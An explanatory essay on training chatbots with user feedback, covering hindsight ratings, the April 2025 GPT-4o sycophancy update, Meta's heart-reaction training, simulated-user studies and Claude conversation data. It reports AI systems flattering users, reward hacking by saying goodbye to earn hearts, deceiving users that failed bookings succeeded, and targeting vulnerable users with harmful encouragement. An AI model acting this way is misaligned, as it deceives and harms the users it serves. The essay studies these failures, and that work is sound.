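Hindsight ratings are best at exposing false confidence and bad recommendations, provided the user acts on the reply and the facts then become known. The shop experiments suggest that training on these ratings also makes a model more likely to point out missing information. When asked which televisions could play 3D films, the model trained on immediate feedback listed all three, while the model trained on hindsight ratings listed two and noted that the third one's description didn't specify.

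Some of this honesty carried over to other tasks. After training only on shop conversations, Llama 3 8B's average score on a set of tests for made-up claims rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight feedback and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. The effect on flattery was much smaller. When users' stated preferences changed, the original model changed its answers 68.5% of the time, and the model trained with hindsight feedback did so 66.7% of the time.

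Ratings given in hindsight are less likely to catch what a chatbot leaves out. In another example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and another for $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The customer overpaid by $180, but the racks did adjust, so the customer learned nothing that would lower the rating. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which reveals the facts about every option and would expose the overpayment, but real shoppers seldom get that information.

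Advice against doing something can be even harder to check. The people in the shop study who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly says that no television in the shop has 8K, the customer leaves with no purchase to be disappointed by, and may be grateful for the frank answer. Similarly, someone whom a chatbot talks out of applying for a job may never learn that they would have got it. A developer who relied on hindsight ratings could end up with an assistant that discourages people too often, because users discover bad purchases more easily than missed opportunities.

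Users may also act on a false belief and go on holding it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found that some users regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, while others adopted conspiracy theories it had validated and acted on them. A user who still believes the theory a month later has good reason to rate the chatbot highly, and may be more grateful than before.

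To detect harms like these, developers need measurements that don't depend on what the user has noticed. An independent price check would have found the cheaper dishwasher, and exam scores showed a harm that the Turkish students' own ratings had missed.

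## Thumbs, reactions and return visits from live users

Few developers can run exams or price checks on their users, but all can count clicks and visits. Signals from live users include thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, emoji reactions, choices between two replies, the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Unlike most paid raters, live users wrote the prompts themselves and need the answers. But most never click, and those who do usually click before acting on the reply.

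### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained about its flattery. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday.

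OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update to GPT‑4o added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes such as fresher data and better use of memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

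An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose flattering replies score 0.2 points lower than otherwise equal ones, and each of three changes raises their score by 0.1. If β is 0.1 and 10% of the starting model's replies are flattering, ideal training without the changes cuts the share to 1.5%. A developer who tested each change separately would see little wrong, because the share would still fall, to 3.9%. With all three changes, it rises to 23%.

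OpenAI tested the combined update before launch. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

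Employees later described the decision to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. OpenAI had tested several candidates on live users, and the winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

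The daily return rate, which covers a longer period than a click, also favored the flattering version. Public complaints did more to expose the problem than either measure. People who complain can say what they dislike, but they may not be typical users. Most of the A/B testers may really have liked HH, just as participants in the three-week trial kept giving sycophantic conversations higher ratings. After the complaints, OpenAI went back to a version from March, which fixed only the worst of the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon described that version as too sycophantic as well.

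OpenAI then said it would treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The testers' unease was justified in April, but we can't tell from one case how often such unease will be justified.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

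OpenAI added its thumbs signal along with several other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the signal contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores correlated strongly (0.95) with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed between versions. They randomly assigned live users to the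 three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model, compared with the first version | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

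The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!" again and again.

The same training roughly halved the number of closing questions such as "How can I help you further?" People who dislike generic closing offers would welcome this, but it happened only because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so the training could remove useful questions too. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The reply that ended with a list of resources had a higher predicted chance of a heart than the one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind.

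The 28% increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, while the change in tone and the loss of helpfulness could affect any of the 100,000. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention (users coming back). New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's replies on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But the most heavily trained version raised the share of replies that received hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if giving hearts caused people to stay, that would raise those odds by only about 0.02%. The published results of the live test don't include retention.

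A user's next message can be more informative than a heart reaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with a correction or more detail in 26.5% of the messages and gave praise in only 1.25%. The researchers then had a model use this feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory replies. They trained on preference pairs, with the rewrite as "chosen" and the original as "rejected".

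Training a chatbot on users' corrections might also give it a different personality than training it on heart reactions. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot bubblier, whereas in a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, professional tone and only 4.9% a casual, friendly one. The two groups used different products, and a language model inferred the WildChat preferences, so the contrast is only suggestive. Corrections are a good way to find misunderstandings and missing details, but they are unlikely to reveal flattery, because users who enjoy it have no reason to correct it.

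### A minority who reward harmful replies

In an older experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and some approved when it encouraged them. Even when these approving users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

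The formula for ideal training helps explain why so few users were enough. It reweights the replies to each prompt separately, so if the prompt reveals what kind of user is writing, the number of such users doesn't affect the result. In practice a small group provides less training data, but 2% was evidently enough.

Developers who look only at the average could easily miss this. Suppose 2% of users go from approving 30% of replies to approving 90%, and nobody else changes. Overall approval rises by 1.2 percentage points, which looks like a modest success.

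The researchers tried to prevent the problem by adding training data that teaches models to avoid harm. This made little difference to the harmful behavior, even when the added data made up as much as 75% of the training set, although the models did better on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but caused a new problem in one where a booking tool kept failing. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the failure. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot tried to talk users out of the trip instead.

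All the users were language models, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that training can exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are.

### Approval in half a million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, who found the users with regrets and the users with conspiracy theories in Claude conversations, also examined which interactions users approve of. They took more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model then marked those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might agree that a user's colleagues are spying on them, call a boyfriend a narcissist, or write every message in a breakup for the user to send.

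The language model also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| What was distorted | Approval where there was potential for distortion | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

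The low approval in the last column is less reassuring than it looks, because the model often picked out those conversations by users' expressions of regret. It therefore mostly missed people who sent a message Claude had written and never regretted it. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, which would explain their high approval.

False beliefs also seem to be more common than distorted actions. In the researchers' separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations, 0.048% contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs of distorted actions. The researchers detected no distorted value judgments. They consider these rates lower bounds, because people don't always tell the chatbot what happened afterward. The potential for distortion was much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and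 lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The approval rates don't show that users liked the distortion itself. A thumbs-up could apply to the whole conversation, and the researchers couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who disliked being agreed with may also have left before a conversation became extreme enough to be marked. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the result, since the researchers found the same pattern within each subject.

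Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also became more common in the rated data during 2025, rising sharply around June. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or fewer people may have been rating conversations to complain about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, leaving a larger share of personal conversations.

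A company that trained directly on these thumbs would risk encouraging replies that distort users' views. To test whether a standard preference model has the same bias, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distorting replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-N sampling, selecting the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets, with a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. The share of distorting replies changed little as the sets grew.

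That is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but it means more training with this model wouldn't solve the problem either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI judge labeled the replies inconsistently. It gave some replies to the same prompt different labels for no apparent reason, and gave others different labels only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

### When success means coming back

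After the April update, OpenAI promised to pay more attention to the long run, but long-term signals such as return visits don't necessarily measure whether users are better off. Like message counts, return visits can rise when answers are incomplete, because a user who got half an answer may have more reason to come back than one who got a full answer. Return visits can also reflect real value. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But a count of visits doesn't show whether people came back because the chatbot helped them or because they still needed help.

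Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning* describes how one company trained for retention in a system with tens of millions of daily users. The paper covers companions, role-play and interactive fiction, and reports that rankings based on single replies didn't reliably predict which models users came back to. The company therefore rewarded its model according to how long people spent reading, whether they kept chatting and whether they returned. In an experiment the paper calls representative, users sent 22.7% more messages, and the number of new users who returned after seven days rose by 14.6%.

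Kaon took precautions against a model that simply wastes people's time. It multiplies the reward for time by

σ(q − q₀)

and by a further penalty for repetitive or empty replies. Here σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, q is a separate quality score and q₀ is the minimum standard. Leaving the penalty aside, a reply 3 points below the standard earns only 5% of the reward for time, and one 3 points above it earns 95%. The company also doesn't count natural endings, such as a farewell or a finished story, as failures. If people start spending longer in the app but returning less often, it withdraws the new model.

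These are sensible precautions against padding, but the final test is still whether people return. Kaon reports no measure of users' sleep, spending or loneliness. Retention may be a reasonable measure for interactive fiction, since people mostly return to stories they enjoy. It is a poor measure for someone trying to give up a companion app, because every relapse counts as a success.

The most extreme examples of long use come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose conversations showed delusional thinking and who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. One user believed he had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed they had awakened a conscious AI.

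A language model labeled the content of each message. The researchers tested which labels predicted how many more messages the conversation would contain, adjusting for how far into the conversation each message came. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told the user their ideas had grand significance.

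This is only a correlation, and people who have fallen in love with a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer whatever it wrote. The study also included only people who had been harmed, so it can't show how often romantic conversations end badly. But reward models learn from correlations. Meta's reward model gave high scores to "bye" because hearts and farewells tend to occur together. A model trained to predict longer conversations could likewise learn to give high scores to declarations of love, whether or not they keep people talking.

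### Written rules on engagement and reliance

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on this subject. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In a description of the Spec, OpenAI says it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn how to write it.

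Both rules require judgment. OpenAI's commitment excludes only "non-beneficial" time, so somebody has to decide whether two hours of late-night role-play benefited the user. A chatbot that follows Anthropic's rule has to guess what the user would endorse, often from a single message.

There is some evidence that OpenAI is trying to follow its Model Spec. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink*, the company has been redesigning ChatGPT to help people solve problems instead of maximizing engagement, and planned reminders to take a break during long sessions. Alongside an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI published early results on how well its models followed the principles across a wide range of scenarios, and reported progress over time and room for improvement.

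Tests by outside researchers have had mixed results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers at MIT found GPT-5, released in August 2025, much better than its predecessor at handling simulated mental health crises, but that it still had trouble responding to users who felt addicted to chatbots. In Huang and colleagues' deliberately difficult test, about a third of the checked replies from Claude Opus 4.6 contained engagement hooks.

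Commercial pressure also continued after the April update. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A team with that goal has a reason to prefer whichever version brings people back, as HH did. But the goal doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rule, because a company can also gain daily users by making a better product or reaching new people.

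Outside researchers can test how often a chatbot flatters people or tries to prolong a conversation. To check what a company optimizes for, they would also need to know which signals it rewards, how heavily it weights each one, and which measurements it uses to decide what to launch. In its second account of the April update, OpenAI listed thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among the results it looks at in A/B tests, but didn't mention return visits. The public learned that HH had done well on daily return visits because employees told reporters.
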